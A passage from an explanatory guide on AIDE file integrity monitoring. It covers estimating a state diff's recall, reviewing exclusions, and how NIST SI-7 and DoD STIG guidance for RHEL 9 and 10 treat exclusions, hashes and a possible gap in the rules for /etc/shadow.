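An evaluator can use the same method to estimate the recall of a state diff, which they can't work out from the report alone. In a run without the agent, they could make 20 changes chosen at random from the kinds that agents make. If 14 appear in the report, the estimated recall is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. The estimate will be too high if the evaluator puts the changes only in obvious places.

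### Reviewing the exclusions

Lehti and colleagues recommend reviewing AIDE's configuration "once in a while", which might mean every day or every week, depending on the administrator's paranoia. A review is much easier if each exclusion has a stated reason, an owner and a date for the next review:

```
# Reason: preview service creates files here all day
# Owner: web team
# Review: 12 April 2027, or when the service is removed
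!/var/cache/thumbs
```

The owner should be someone who knows how the service uses the files, because an exclusion can become more dangerous when a new program starts to read the excluded files. Reviewing 60 exclusions twice a year, at five minutes each, would take ten hours a year. Keeping old versions of the list on another machine would help an investigator find out what the monitor skipped on the day of a break-in.

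The administrator can test whether an exclusion is still needed by removing it for a week and counting the extra lines in the reports. If the service it was written for is gone, there may be no extra lines after the first scan. Microsoft's old exclusions for Exchange show why this is worth checking.

The first AIDE scan after an exclusion is removed will list every file in the directory as new. An administrator who accepts them all without looking could add an intruder's file to the trusted baseline. It is safer to delete any files the service can recreate, then inspect the rest.

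### What the standards require

NIST's control SI-7 requires an organisation to use integrity tools to detect unauthorised changes, but lets it choose which software, firmware and information to cover and how to respond to a change. FedRAMP's copy of the catalogue, last modified in May 2026, doesn't mention exclusions in SI-7 or its enhancements. NIST's discussion of the control, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SI-7*, lists operating systems, drivers and applications among its examples of software. An organisation could therefore meet SI-7 while excluding all of `/var` if it had chosen to cover nothing there. An auditor can compare the organisation's chosen scope with its ignore list and question any path that appears in both.

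The US Department of Defense derives more detailed hardening guides from NIST's catalogue. In one release of its guide for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 9, reproduced in Tenable's *RHEL 9 must use a file integrity tool*, the only advice on exclusions is that administrators should exclude logs and other files they expect to change frequently, to reduce unnecessary notifications. Following this advice alone would not satisfy the PCI DSS requirement to monitor audit logs.

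The guide for version 10 no longer gives this as an instruction. STIG View's *RHEL 10 must use a file integrity tool* states only that AIDE excludes logs and other volatile files by default. The guide requires SHA-512 hashes on every rule that selects files. STIG Viewer's *RHEL 10 must be configured so that the file integrity tool verifies* (2026) also requires checking access control lists, which can grant permissions beyond a file's ordinary permission bits.

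To verify the hashes, an inspector searches the configuration for lines that contain the name of a hash. An exclusion such as `!/var/log` contains none, so the search doesn't return it, and a machine can pass this check with any number of exclusions. Other guidance covers how often to scan. Tenable's *Ensure filesystem integrity is regularly checked* gives settings for a daily scan, while ComplianceAsCode's *Rules Related To 'aide'* accepts a weekly one and requires AIDE to notify designated staff of changes.

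The sample output in the version 10 guide also shows a possible gap in a file that AIDE does watch, `/etc/shadow`, which stores users' password hashes. The sample applies its main attribute group to this file, and that group combines `growing` with a SHA-512 hash, which would suit a log. Under its definition of `growing`, AIDE would apparently accept text added to the end of `/etc/shadow`. An administrator with similar rules should remove `growing` from the group and use it only for logs. They can test the change by adding a line to a harmless test file under the same rule.
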